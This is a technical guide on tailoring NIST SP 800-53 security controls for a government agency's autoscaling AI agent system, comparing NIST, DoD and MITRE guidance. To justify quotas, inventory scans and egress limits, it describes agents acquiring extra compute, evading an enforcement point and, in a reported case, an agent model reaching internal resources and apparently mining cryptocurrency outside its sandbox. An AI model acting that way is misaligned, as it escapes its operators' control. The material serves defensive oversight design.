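A conditional rule needs machinery to carry it out, and the catalog has controls that provide some of it. In the tables of SP 800-53B, 13 control enhancements have the word "dynamic" in their titles. None of them is in the low, moderate or high baseline. These eight are the most relevant to the agency:

| Enhancement | What can change during operation | Base control in the moderate baseline? |
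|---|---|---|
| AC-2(6) | The privileges of an account | Yes |
| AC-2(8) | The accounts themselves, which the system creates and disables as needed | Yes |
| AC-4(3) | The rules on where information may flow | Yes |
| AC-16(1) | The security labels attached to users and information | No |
| IA-4(5) | The identifiers of users and devices | Yes |
| IA-5(10) | The link between an identity and its credentials | Yes |
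| IR-4(2) | The system's configuration, in response to an incident | Yes |
| SC-7(20) | Which components the system isolates from the rest | Yes |

The other five are IA-3(3), IR-4(9), RA-3(3), SA-11(8) and SC-48(1). SA-11(8), dynamic code analysis, means testing a program by running it and has little to do with systems that change. The latest catalog release that NIST lists, from August 27, 2025, added three controls or enhancements and revised one, none of them among the 13.

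Counting titles is a crude test because it misses controls with other names, such as CM-3(5) (automated security response), IA-10 (adaptive authentication) and SI-14 (non-persistence), which are not in any security baseline either. It also leaves out controls in the baselines that do deal with change. The moderate baseline includes CM-3 (approving configuration changes), CM-4 (analyzing their impact), CM-8(1) (keeping the component inventory current) and CM-8(3) (detecting unauthorized components).

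These controls let people govern changes to a system, but the baselines provide very little for changing the protections themselves as the system runs. Perhaps the nearest exception is AC-2(2), which requires automatic management of temporary and emergency accounts.

NIST leaves organizations to decide through tailoring whether they need controls that are in no baseline. But an agency that followed the moderate baseline exactly would have none of the 13 controls, and an assessor who checked its plan against that baseline would find nothing missing. To add them, someone on the staff has to know they exist. That is not a safe assumption, because Lubell observes that people who tailor baselines inside an organization may know their own system well and the details of SP 800-53 less well. They usually start from a baseline, or from an overlay if one applies, so an overlay for AI could supply some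 of the missing controls.

The agency should add at least AC-4(3), so that the enforcement point can close the network whenever the database tool is on. SC-7(20) would let the agency cut off a node that fails a check without stopping the other nodes. AC-2(8) would give each sub-agent an account that lasts only until its task ends. The moderate baseline already includes the base control for each of these enhancements, so staff would be extending controls they have to build anyway.

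AC-16(1) is a harder choice. It could help with the leak through the agent's memory, because a label on a sensitive record could follow the text into the agent's working files, where the enforcement point could check for it before a message went out. But AC-16(1) requires its base control, AC-16, which is not in any baseline. The agency would first have to build a labeling scheme for all its records, and the labels would still have to stay attached when the agent paraphrased the text.

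### Tailoring for the worst state or for the current one

The agency could avoid conditional rules altogether. For each control, its staff would find the most dangerous state the envelope allows, choose the value that this state requires, and apply it all the time. If v(s) is the strictness that a control needs in state s, and E is the envelope, worst-state tailoring sets the control permanently to

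V = max over s in E of v(s).

Conditional tailoring sets the level of protection to v(m), where m is the state that the enforcement point measures. The protection is too weak whenever v(m) < v(s), meaning that the real state s requires more protection than the measured one. Worst-state tailoring cannot fail this way because it uses no measurement, but it relies on something to keep the system inside E.

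That reliability can take a lot of analyst time. Suppose the network opens once a day for three hours, and an analyst spends five minutes on each log review. Worst-state tailoring applies the 15-minute interval around the clock, which means 96 reviews a day, or eight hours of work. The conditional rule requires one review before the network opens and 12 more by the time it closes, which take 65 minutes in total. It saves nearly seven hours of an analyst's time each day, and it may also produce better reviews, since a person who reads 96 mostly empty reports a day is likely to start skimming.

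The agency has to weigh this saving against the risk of misreading the state. If the sensor reports an open network as closed, an intruder may have up to 24 hours before the next review instead of 15 minutes. The opposite mistake only causes some unnecessary reviews. The plan's one-minute limit catches a sensor that stops reporting, but not one that keeps reporting the wrong state. To catch that, the agency needs a second measurement from an independent source, such as a count of the traffic leaving the network.

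Conditional rules are also harder to assess. An assessor needs one test for a fixed interval but five for the conditional rule, to cover its two values, the two changeovers and a lost reading. The total stays manageable if staff tie their conditional controls to the same few conditions. If ten controls all depend on the network mode, they have two sets of values between them, but if they depend on ten unrelated on-off conditions, they have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, which is too many for an assessor to test.

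Both approaches assume that staff can rank a control's values from lax to strict, which is not always possible. AC-12, for example, ends a user's session under conditions the organization sets. Ending the agent's session at the first sign of trouble limits misuse, but it may leave a set of records half updated. No setting is safest in every respect, so staff must choose which harm to risk.

Fixed values make sense for the agency where the strict setting is easy to maintain or a mistake would be irreversible. Encryption of the stored weights, SC-28(1), meets both conditions, since it takes little effort to leave on and nobody can recall stolen weights. Log review is a better candidate for a conditional rule, because frequent review takes a lot of work and the agency can measure the network mode in more than one way.

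## Starting from the existing guidance for AI systems

So far the agency's staff have tailored the moderate baseline on their own. They could avoid much of that work by using an overlay, which is a reusable set of tailoring decisions for one technology, community or environment. NIST is writing overlays for AI, but by early December 2026 it had not published even a draft of one for AI agents. For now, staff can draw on an outline of NIST's first AI overlay, a Defense Department guide, and SAFE-AI, a framework by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.

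### NIST's overlay project

NIST opened the project for comment on August 14, 2025 with a concept paper that proposed overlays for five uses of AI:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- developing AI systems

According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, predictive AI forecasts outcomes from past data, as in credit underwriting. The concept paper's example of an agent was modest; ExecutiveGov described it as an office copilot that can create calendar entries. The agency's agent runs on a fine-tuned language model and starts sub-agents, so it would need both the generative and the multi-agent overlay.

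In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for discussion at a workshop. It also announced five reports, in their planned order of release:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
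| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, single and multiple |

The guidance for agents comes last in the series. NIST planned to issue drafts of IR 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on June 30, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. It had first hoped to release a draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, but that date slipped.

NIST last updated the project page on October 20, 2026. The page lists the concept paper and the outline but no draft of any of the five reports, and none had appeared by early December. The project is easy to mistake for a finished overlay because NIST lists it in an online repository next to finished ones, such as the overlay for supply chain risk.

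NIST has issued other security documents for AI in the meantime, including a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, released on December 16, 2025 (National Law Review). The profile follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which covers an organization's security as a whole and does not select controls for individual systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents involving agents and refers to the same framework.

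*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft dated November 9, 2026, classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. It builds on NIST's AI 100-2 series, from which the overlay project takes its list of attacks. NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on agents, and the draft has a separate index of attacks on them. It still selects no controls, but it gives whoever writes the agent overlay a better list of attacks to start from.

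### How the outline builds an overlay

NIST's method has three steps. NIST first matches the attacks in the 2025 edition of AI 100-2 to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that an organization should already have because the moderate baseline includes them. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case.

Each entry records whether the control is in the moderate baseline, which phases of the AI life cycle it applies to, what the writers assume, how they tailor the control, and which attacks it addresses. Tailoring can mean recommending a parameter value, changing the control's wording, or adding to its discussion. In SP 800-53, the discussion that follows a control explains it but adds no requirements, so an organization could ignore a new paragraph of discussion and still satisfy the control.

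The moderate baseline is the right starting point for the agency's system, though NIST has asked for comments on that assumption and may change it. NIST may include an enhancement without its base control, on the assumption that the underlying IT system already has it. This second assumption holds for most of the enhancements the agency wants, but not for AC-16(1), the enhancement on security labels, because no baseline includes AC-16.

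The outline covers two examples of predictive AI, one that forecasts equipment failures from sensor data and one that screens job applicants' résumés. In both, the model's output goes into a fixed workflow that produces something such as a work order or an interview list. The agency's agent chooses its own next step, so neither example closely matches its situation.

NIST wrote out 11 sample entries and named 48 more controls and enhancements that it might include. All 11 entries add discussion, one also recommends a parameter value, and none changes a control's wording. Five of the 11 are in the moderate baseline. None of the 59 is among the 13 enhancements with "dynamic" in their titles, although NIST says the list is incomplete.

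### Four entries and what they say about change

AC-6, least privilege, is the entry closest to the agency's problem. NIST applies it to people and to software accounts, including those of AI agents. NIST says organizations should consider giving training pipelines and the services that run models their own identities, and limiting service accounts to specific data, model files and compute. It also expects the permissions of people, and of software acting for them, to change "throughout the lifecycle."

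That sentence mentions changing permissions but gives no rule for them. The outline divides the life cycle into training, deployment and maintenance, but the agency's agent may gain and lose permissions ten times in an afternoon of deployment. The statement of AC-6 also has no parameters, so NIST has no value to set. To create a binding requirement, an overlay would have to change the control's wording or add an enhancement.

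**CM-2** requires a baseline configuration, which is an approved record of a system's components and settings and is unrelated to a control baseline. NIST includes "dynamic models" in that record, along with infrastructure, software and data pipelines. But it marks the entry as applying to training and maintenance, not deployment, when the agency's system changes most.

CM-2 has parameters for how often and in what circumstances staff review the configuration, but NIST leaves both blank. The control also requires a review whenever someone installs or upgrades a component, so a strict assessor could ask for one each time a node starts. The agency can avoid this by recording one master image, a range of 4 to 20 nodes, and the list of 12 tools, instead of each individual node. A new node then matches the record, so the record doesn't change.

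RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, is the only entry with a value. NIST recommends scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organization bases on a risk assessment. In the accompanying discussion, NIST asks organizations to consider "dynamic compute resources" among the parts that need scanning.

This is a simple conditional rule, since an event during operation can trigger a scan. However, NIST does not define "significant" or set the interval, and a new tool or a longer allowlist would not clearly count as a change to the model or pipeline. The agency has to settle all three points.

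In SI-4(2), on automated monitoring, NIST asks for tools that track all activity around a deployed model, detect attempts to subvert it, and identify behavior "outside of established parameters." This guidance does not mention changes in permissions, models or compute, and it leaves the alert thresholds to the organization. If the agency used a single threshold, one low enough for four nodes would raise false alarms when the system ran on twenty, and one high enough for twenty could miss a real attack on four. Staff could set the threshold per node, with separate values for an open and a closed network.

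The outline's entry for SC-7(10), on exfiltration, bears on the protection of weights.

### The Defense Department's tailoring guide

Unlike NIST's outline, the Defense Department's AI guide is complete and covers every AI system that the department or its contractors operate. Its starting point is stricter than NIST's because the department uses the CNSS rules to select controls for all its systems, including those that do not handle national security information. Most of the threats in the guide come from MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalog of attack techniques that people have used against AI systems or demonstrated in research.

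An appendix divides the life cycle into design, development, deployment and monitoring. For each phase, one table lists threats and another lists controls, with separate columns for the infrastructure layer and the model. The deployment phase has 23 threats, including model theft and "cost harvesting", in which an attacker runs up the victim's computing bill. The monitoring phase has three threats and five controls. DoD presents the lists as a starting point, and each program decides which controls suit its system.

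The two columns help divide the work. In deployment, DoD assigns contingency planning (CP-2) and reconfiguration during an incident (IR-4(2)) to the infrastructure, and the encryption of stored data (SC-28(1)) to the model. IR-4(2) is the only one of the 13 "dynamic" enhancements that appears in the appendix.

DoD recognizes that AI systems "may change on an ongoing basis while in operations," for example through updated training data, added models or a new technical approach. When a team adds a model to an authorized system, it must assess the model and scan it for vulnerabilities, but it typically needs no new authorization unless the risk changes. DoD also calls it essential to define retraining conditions before the system goes into operation, which is close to conditional tailoring.

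These provisions cover models and data, but DoD gives no comparable rule for adding a node or enabling a tool. Its five deployment examples (local servers, cloud, hybrid cloud, weapons systems and edge devices) do not include a software agent that calls tools. DoD also sets no parameter values, and it expects that its AI office and system owners will still need to decide how often to monitor performance.

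The guide also excludes zero trust, an approach to security in which a system checks each request separately and trusts nobody merely for being inside the network. DoD reasons that zero trust protects data whether or not AI is involved, so an AI guide need not explain how the two fit together. That is fair for a model that sorts images, but the omission matters more for an agent. The agency's enforcement point is effectively a zero-trust device because it decides on every request the agent makes. The agency will have to look to general zero-trust guidance for help designing it.

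DoD advises owners to examine an AI system's outputs and consider whether its impact rating is still right, at least at every reauthorization. This recommendation is worth copying for any system because the review gives the authorizing official a regular chance to correct a FIPS 199 rating that understates the harm an agent can do.

### MITRE's SAFE-AI

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, divide an AI system into four elements:

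| Element | What it includes | In the agency's system |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infrastructure, network, compute and storage | Nodes and network |
| AI platform | Applications, AI software and the operating system | The software that runs the agent, and the enforcement point |
| AI model | The program that turns input into output | The fine-tuned weights |
| AI data | Data for training and tuning | The agency's records |

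They then go through 40 threats, most of them linked to entries in ATLAS. For each threat, they explain the concern, list relevant controls under each element, and describe the residual risk, meaning what remains after the controls are in place. Based on this analysis, they recommend including 100 SP 800-53 controls in the security plans of AI systems. Another appendix has interview questions and model answers for assessors, with the placeholder "[XYZ]" wherever an organization must supply its own value.

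MITRE's publication covers agents better than the other two. One of the threats it lists, excessive agency, arises when an AI component has tools, permissions or freedom to act beyond what its work requires. Kressel and colleagues recommend AC-6 and CM-7 (least functionality) in the environment, and add AC-5 (separation of duties) in the platform. They would also require human approval for all of the component's actions, which seems impractical for an agent that queries a database hundreds of times a day. They acknowledge, as a residual risk, that it may be difficult to anticipate every way in which giving an AI component agency could cause trouble.

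A second threat, insecure plugin design, covers tools with weak access controls or poor checks on their input. Kressel and colleagues also concede here that each plugin brings its own risks, so staff may not find them all. An authorizing official needs to know about such limits before accepting the remaining risk, and staff could copy the relevant passages into the authorization package almost unchanged.

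Existing guidance covers change unevenly. Kressel and colleagues call for continual testing to detect unexpected changes in models, and they offer a useful rule about sensitive data. Exposing a locally run model to sensitive information does not put that information into the model as long as its weights stay the same, but if the weights change afterwards, staff must treat the model itself as sensitive. The agency's decision to protect its fine-tuned weights more strictly than the published ones follows from this rule.

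But none of the 40 threats is about a system that grows, shrinks or switches tools. The entry on cost harvesting, for example, gives the residual risks as higher costs and poorer service. An attacker who floods the agency's agent with work could also make it start 16 extra nodes, some or all of which may hold copies of the weights.

### The three documents compared

| | NIST outline (January 2026) | DoD guide (July 2025) | Kressel and colleagues, SAFE-AI (April 2025) |
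|---|---|---|---|
| Starting baseline | Moderate baseline of SP 800-53B | CNSS baselines | The organization's own baseline |
| Threat source | NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition | Mainly MITRE ATLAS | MITRE ATLAS |
| Agents covered? | Only in passing; separate report planned | No | Partly, through excessive agency and insecure plugins |
| Runtime change covered? | Mentioned in discussion, without rules | Partly, for new models and retraining | Partly, for changes to models and data |
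| Parameter values given? | One of 11 entries, and that one leaves a blank | No | No |

### The case for continuity

NIST and MITRE both argue that organizations can secure AI largely with existing methods and controls. NIST holds that they can manage the risks with "methods similar to those required for any type of software" and that its Risk Management Framework needs no modification for AI. Kressel and colleagues apply the argument to assessment. Because they express AI threats through existing controls, assessors can keep a familiar process and need to change only the affected parts of an assessment plan.

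Agencies have a good practical reason to want this to be true, because they already have staff, contracts and software for SP 800-53, and a separate method for AI would take years to build. AI systems also run on ordinary servers and networks, where a stolen password does as much harm as anywhere else.

All three documents draw their controls from the same catalog, SP 800-53. Kressel and colleagues list 100 controls and mark 78 as in the moderate baseline, seven as only in the high baseline, and 15 as in no baseline. A moderate system that adds AI therefore already has most of these controls and has 22 others to consider. Whether the catalog is sufficient is still open, since NIST has asked reviewers if the overlays need controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

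The table shows that the three documents cover change during operation less well. None has a rule for added nodes or newly enabled tools, and of the 13 "dynamic" enhancements, DoD recommends one and the other two documents recommend none. This does not refute the continuity argument, because the missing enhancements are in the catalog. The catalog seems to carry over to a system like the agency's, but nobody has yet selected the controls such a system needs. The documents also lack parameter values, but NIST deliberately leaves most of those to organizations. The agency would still have to make the selection and set the values itself.

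Existing practice carries over least well to assessment. SAFE-AI changes three steps of the framework (Prepare, Select and Assess) and leaves Monitor largely as it was, although monitoring has to catch most of the agency's changes. Kressel and colleagues themselves warn that AI systems are often non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different results, and that assessors used to traditional systems may miss AI-specific threats.

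How much this matters depends on where a control operates. If an assessor requests a twenty-first node and the enforcement point refuses, that is good evidence that it will refuse the next such request, because the rule is ordinary software. If the assessor asks the model to reveal a record and it declines, a slightly reworded request may still succeed. Familiar methods should work for controls outside the model. For a safeguard that relies on the model's own behavior, one successful test shows little, so assessors need many trials and a stated failure rate. None of the three documents specifies how many trials are needed or what failure rate is acceptable.

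### How to use these documents now

A practitioner should begin with the organization's own baseline and tailoring decisions, then check them against SAFE-AI. For each of the 40 threats, staff record whether it applies, in which of the four elements, and whether the plan already has the recommended controls. For most threats, it will. The 22 controls outside the moderate baseline need more attention, and a risk assessment should justify any that staff add.

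For the agency, AC-24 (access control decisions) is a strong candidate. No baseline includes it, and it requires an organization to apply its access decisions to each request before granting access, which is the enforcement point's job. CM-14 (signed components) is another candidate because it blocks software without a valid digital signature, a sensible condition for nodes that start unattended.

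DoD's tables are most useful for assigning responsibility. Staff can sort the tailored controls into infrastructure controls and model controls, then name an owner for each group. Organizations outside DoD should not adopt the tables whole, because they build on CNSS baselines that assume a more hostile environment.

NIST's outline is best treated as a template. Its format is clear, and the agency can add a field for the runtime state that NIST's version lacks. The RA-5 entry might look like this, with illustrative values:

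| Field | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| Control | RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | Nodes 5 to 20 all start from one master image |
| When to scan | At deployment, after every significant change, and every 7 days |
| "Significant change" | New weights, new agent software, a new tool on the list, or a new address on the allowlist |
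| What to scan | The master image and the four permanent nodes |
| Runtime state | Starting a node from a scanned image requires no new scan; the software shuts down any extra node after 7 days |
| Attacks addressed | NISTAML.024 and NISTAML.026, as in NIST's entry |

A set of such entries amounts to a local overlay that the agency can reuse for its next agent. For threats, staff should consult the November 2026 draft on attacks against agents as well as the 2025 edition that NIST used. They can still send comments on the draft until December 18.

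The security plan should state the status of each source accurately. There is no "NIST AI overlay" for an agency to follow yet, and even the finished overlays will be voluntary. The plan can describe the outline as a discussion draft about predictive AI and assign someone to check NIST's project page each month. When a draft of IR 8605D appears, that person should compare it with the local overlay entry by entry. NIST plans to release the final overlays in several data formats, so software may be able to do part of the comparison if the agency keeps its own overlay in a machine-readable file.

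## Setting controls for compute that grows and shrinks

None of the AI guidance available so far has a rule for a processor node that runs for only 40 minutes, so agency staff must set its controls themselves. The most important controls in the catalog for this are CM-8 (component inventory), SC-6 (resource availability), SC-5 (denial-of-service protection) and AC-20 (use of external systems). NIST (2025) left the baselines unchanged in its latest catalog update and lists none of these four controls as revised.

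### How nodes start and stop

In most large systems an autoscaler, a program that matches the number of servers to the work, makes the decision. It repeatedly counts the tasks in hand and asks the data center's management software to start or stop machines. Suppose each of the agency's nodes can handle eight tasks at once. If q is the number of tasks waiting or running, the autoscaler aims for

n = min(20, max(4, q/8 rounded up))

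nodes. With 90 tasks, it runs 12. A new node boots from the master image, loads the weights and begins taking tasks. When demand falls, the autoscaler stops sending it work and shuts it down after its last task.

An employee can also request nodes for a large job. The agent can get them less obviously, even without permission to start a node, by splitting one task among 100 sub-agents, which lengthens the queue and brings the node count to 13. The log should therefore record which task caused each node to start.

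The owner of the hardware may also take nodes away. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which AI agents ran model-training experiments on four nodes. The platform took back three of them, at hours 46, 70 and 94. When this happens, the inventory has to record that the node stopped and that neither the agent nor its users ordered the stop.

Normal use is also hard to define. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tracked one model, with the same agent software, through six tasks. The agent kept all four of its GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculation) busy most consistently in the earlier stages of training a model. It used them in short bursts in reinforcement learning, and barely used the one GPU it had on a task about agent software. An alarm for unusual GPU activity would probably go off whenever the agent changed tasks.

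Each new node is a new system component, even if it is identical to other nodes, because it has its own memory, disk and network address. Staff need evidence that it was in the inventory, had the approved settings and sent its records to the permanent log. Without an inventory entry, staff don't know to patch or monitor it. In its guidance on managing hardware, NIST warns that attackers can use unmanaged devices as a persistent base for attacks on the rest of a network.

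### CM-8: keeping an inventory of short-lived nodes

CM-8, which requires an inventory of system components, is in all three baselines. The inventory must accurately reflect the system and list every component exactly once. The organization decides what to record about each component and how often to review and update the inventory. According to myctrl.tools' *CM-8 System Component Inventory*, FedRAMP requires cloud service providers to review and update it at least monthly, and to supply it monthly or when something changes.

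NIST leaves the inventory's level of detail to the organization, but the inventory should list each machine separately, because an investigator who finds a suspicious log entry has to know which machine produced it and whether that machine still exists. A single entry for a "pool of up to 20 nodes" is enough for the configuration record under CM-2.

Many organizations fill their inventories by scanning the network. If a node lives for L minutes and a scan takes place every T minutes, the chance that a scan catches it is L/T, as long as L is no greater than T and the node's start has nothing to do with the time of the scan. For a 40-minute node and a daily scan, that is

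40/1,440 = 2.8%.

If the agency starts 100 such nodes in a day, the scan finds about three and misses the other 97. Nothing in the report looks wrong, because it is accurate for the moment the scan ran. The scan may find even fewer, since staff tend to schedule scans for the middle of the night, when the autoscaler has probably cut the system back to its four permanent nodes.

The autoscaler can avoid the problem by registering each node when it creates it. It first checks the image's digital signature to confirm that the image is approved. It then adds the node to the inventory under a new identifier, and only afterwards gives the node network access and the model weights. When the node stops, the autoscaler records the time in the inventory. Identifiers should never repeat, because several nodes may use the same network address in one day and a record based on addresses would merge them.

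But registration covers only the nodes that the autoscaler starts. An intruder, or an engineer in a hurry, could start one some other way.

| Share of nodes found | Scan once a day | Scan every 15 minutes | Registration at creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by the autoscaler, runs 40 minutes | 2.8% | All | All |
| Started some other way, runs 40 minutes | 2.8% | All | None |
| Started some other way, runs 5 minutes | 0.3% | 33% | None |

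The agency needs both methods, and the moderate baseline already includes CM-8(1) for registration and CM-8(3) for finding unauthorized components. A daily scan alone cannot satisfy CM-8(1), which requires an inventory update as part of every installation and removal. CM-8(2), automated maintenance of the inventory, is only in the high baseline, but the agency should add it because 100 nodes a day are too many to enter by hand. NIST notes in CM-8(2) that virtual machines are hard to monitor because they are not visible on the network when not in use. The agency should also add CM-8(8), automated location tracking, which is in no baseline. It would check that every node is in the one data center whose physical security the agency inherits.

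The entries in the plan could read as follows.

| Parameter | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CM-8, information recorded | Identifier, image version, location, start and stop times, and the task that caused the start | An investigator can trace a log entry to a machine that no longer exists |
| CM-8, update and review | Update at every start and stop; staff review monthly | The list changes too often for people to maintain, but they can check that the process works |
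| CM-8(3), search for unregistered nodes | Every 15 minutes; cut off network access and notify the security staff | A 40-minute node cannot fall between two scans |

The inventory could still miss a node that runs for five minutes. Staff can find it afterwards by comparing the inventory with the data center's record of machines started, or with the bill if they rent the machines.

### SC-6 and SC-5: limiting how far the system can grow

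SC-6 requires an organization to allocate resources by priority, quota or another method it specifies. NIST's aim is to protect availability by preventing one user or process from using up the resources. A quota also limits how much an AI agent can attempt.

No baseline includes SC-6, and NIST's outline for predictive AI omits it too. The outline also omits CM-8 and AC-20, but this matters less because both are in the moderate baseline that the outline builds on. An agency could fully follow the baseline and the outline and still have no quota on compute.

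For its SC-6 entry, the agency allocates nodes by quota: at most 20 in total, eight for any one task, and 200 node-hours a day. The total comes from the operating envelope. The task limit keeps the agent from splitting its work to claim every node. The four permanent nodes use 4 × 24 = 96 node-hours of the daily limit, which leaves 104, enough to run all 16 extra nodes for 6.5 hours. Without the daily limit, a runaway task that began on a Friday evening could hold its eight nodes until Monday. When the daily allowance runs out, the autoscaler returns to four nodes, and employees' tasks take priority over tasks created by sub-agents.

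*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a working quota of this sort for agents that run machine-learning experiments. Each service checks the agent's permissions and remaining budget with a shared authorization service before executing a call, then records the cost when the work is complete. Once an agent has spent its budget, it cannot start anything else that costs money, and the platform stops any training run in progress.

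An agency that copies the design should reserve each call's expected cost when it approves the call. Otherwise an agent with $10 left could submit twenty $5 calls at once, and all of them might pass the check before the software recorded any of their costs.

In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) also include resource limits in an agent's operating envelope. A protective response may narrow what the agent can do, but expanding it requires a new decision. They have not tested their method in practice, but this rule makes sense for a node quota. Software may cut the limit from 20 to 12 during an incident, but only the official may raise it to 24.

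SC-5 covers denial of service, in which events such as a flood of requests make a system unavailable. It is in all three baselines, so the agency keeps it despite rating availability low. The organization lists the types of event it expects and chooses controls for each. NIST mentions extra capacity and redundancy among the usual remedies. These work well for an ordinary website, but adding nodes to the agency's system can create more copies of the weights.

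The agency's SC-5 entry therefore lists floods from outside and from its own sub-agents, and sets the same control for both. The autoscaler may add at most four nodes in ten minutes, and a person must approve any growth beyond 12 nodes caused by a single user or task. A rush of legitimate requests will have to wait a little, which a system with low availability needs can tolerate.

The agent could also overwhelm someone else's service, perhaps by accident. SC-5(1), which restricts attacks on other systems, is not in any baseline. The agency adds it and sets a limit of 60 requests a minute to any one outside address, counted across all nodes.

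### What more compute does to risk

Twenty nodes can run five times as many sub-agents as four. If some small fraction of their actions are harmful attempts, such as trying to get around the enforcement point, those attempts also come five times as fast. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, r the number of attempts per node per hour, n the number of nodes and t the hours until the next log review. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success before anyone looks is

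P = 1 − (1 − p)^(rnt).

This example uses invented numbers, with p as 1 in 10,000, r as 10 and t as 24 hours, the agency's review interval while its network is closed. With four nodes, there are 960 attempts between reviews and P is 9%. Increasing to twenty nodes raises the number of attempts to 4,800 and P to 38%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. But agents that share notes can learn from each other's failures, which raises that chance.

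There is some evidence that agents make use of extra compute. When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget from $500 to $1,000, results improved in three of the four model-benchmark pairs they tested. In the four-day campaign that *Athanor* describes, the agents worked for about 9% of their time and waited for jobs to finish for 87% of it. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, so more GPUs would probably have let the same agents try more in those four days.

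Adding nodes also adds log records to review. At 2,000 records per node per hour, a daily review covers 192,000 records with four nodes and 960,000 with twenty. An analyst who has five minutes in both cases will read a smaller share of the larger log.

Both problems have the same remedy, which is to schedule reviews by node-hours instead of by the clock. Four nodes running for 24 hours make 96 node-hours. If a review is due after every 96 node-hours, the interval while the network is closed becomes

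t(n) = 96/n hours,

or 24 hours with four nodes and 4.8 hours with twenty. Each review then covers 960 attempts and 192,000 records, whatever the number of nodes. The SC-6 quota of 200 node-hours a day also caps the work at about two such reviews a day.

This works less well when the network is open. Four nodes use one node-hour in 15 minutes, but twenty use it in three, and a review takes five. The agency could have software screen the activity first and an analyst read what it flags, or the official could lower the node limit while the network is open. Keeping the 15-minute interval is defensible only if the official knows that each review then covers up to five times as much activity.

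Other parameters respond to the node count differently, and some should not respond at all.

| Parameter | 4 nodes | 20 nodes | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-6, log review with the network closed | Every 24 hours | Every 4.8 hours | Keeps the activity per review constant |
| AU-4, log storage for one day | 192,000 records | 960,000 records | Every node writes its own records |
| AC-7, failed logins before an account locks | 3 | 3 | A limit of 3 per node would allow 60 guesses |
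| SC-5(1), requests to one outside address | 60 a minute | 60 a minute | The outside service receives the total |
| CM-8(3), search for unregistered nodes | Every 15 minutes | Every 15 minutes | Depends on how long nodes live |

The AC-7 row is easy to get wrong because login software often counts failed attempts separately on each machine. Staff should test the limit by making failed login attempts from several nodes at once. Limits on outbound bandwidth have the same problem.

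### AC-20 and compute that the agent obtains for itself

An agent could get unauthorized processors inside the boundary if it found a password for the data center's management software and used it to start nodes directly. The best protection is to keep such passwords out of the agent's reach. In Meng and colleagues' system, the platform holds the credentials for all the outside providers, and the agent has a single key whose permissions and budget the platform controls. The agency can similarly let only the autoscaler's account start nodes. If the agent does start a node, the CM-8(3) search should find the node within 15 minutes.

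An agent could get compute outside the boundary by opening a cloud account, running programs on a free service or breaking into someone else's computer. The agency's inventory, scans and bills would not show this compute, because it is not on the agency's network or account.

AC-20 governs external systems of this kind and is in all three baselines. In part (a), the organization sets terms under which "authorized individuals" may use external systems to access its own system or handle its information. In part (b), it prohibits certain types of external system. AC-20(1), in the moderate and high baselines, requires the organization to verify the controls on an external system, or have an agreement with the organization that hosts it, before allowing those individuals to use it.

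The wording of part (a) does not suit an agent because it refers to authorized individuals, who NIST explains are personnel, contractors and others on whom the organization can impose rules of behavior. An agent cannot sign such rules, and a sentence in its instructions is a weak substitute. The agency therefore relies on part (b), which applies to the system no matter who is using it. Under part (b), the agency prohibits the agent from using any computer, cloud account or hosted AI model that the security plan does not list. The agency records as its reason that it could not log, limit or switch off the agent's work there.

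A prohibition has to be enforced, and a closed network enforces it completely. If the network is open, staff have to check what each approved address can do as well as who runs it. For example, some code-hosting sites will run a program for anyone who uploads one, so an address approved for storing code may also supply compute.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes a burst of security violations from the servers on which the team was training the model. The alerts included attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first learned of the problem from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the training data it was watching. The team classes the episode as unsafe behavior that arose without any instruction and outside the intended sandbox, the confined environment for the agent's programs.

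SC-7(5), which blocks network traffic unless someone has approved it, should have stopped the connections. SI-4(4), which requires monitoring of inbound and outbound traffic, is the kind of control that revealed them. Both are in the moderate baseline. The compute controls would have helped less. The servers were legitimate, so an inventory would have listed them, and a quota limits how many processors an agent has without restricting how it uses them. High GPU activity is normal on a training server, so the destination of the traffic was a much better warning sign.

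### What a cloud provider supplies, and how to check isolation

The agency's plan keeps every node in one data center. If the agency later rented nodes from a cloud provider, it could inherit some controls in full and would share others. A typical division would be:

| Control | Provider's part | Agency's part |
|---|---|---|
| PE-3, physical access | Guards, locks and badges | Using only the locations that the provider's assessment covers |
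| CM-8, inventory | The physical machines | The virtual nodes that run on them |
| SC-5, denial of service | Floods of network traffic | Floods of valid requests, and the autoscaler's response |
| SC-6, resource availability | A limit on machines per account | Limits per task and per day |
| SC-4, shared resources | Clearing memory between customers | Clearing memory between its own tasks |

The inventory is split because CM-8 requires organizations to leave out components that belong to another system. The provider's account limit is worth requesting even though the agency has its own quota, because the provider would still refuse the twenty-first node if a fault or an intruder disabled the autoscaler's limit.

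Sharing is a harder problem with accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that run AI models. When customers use an accelerator in turn, one might read data that the previous customer left in memory. Customers who each use part of it at the same time might also learn something about each other's work from how long their own operations take.

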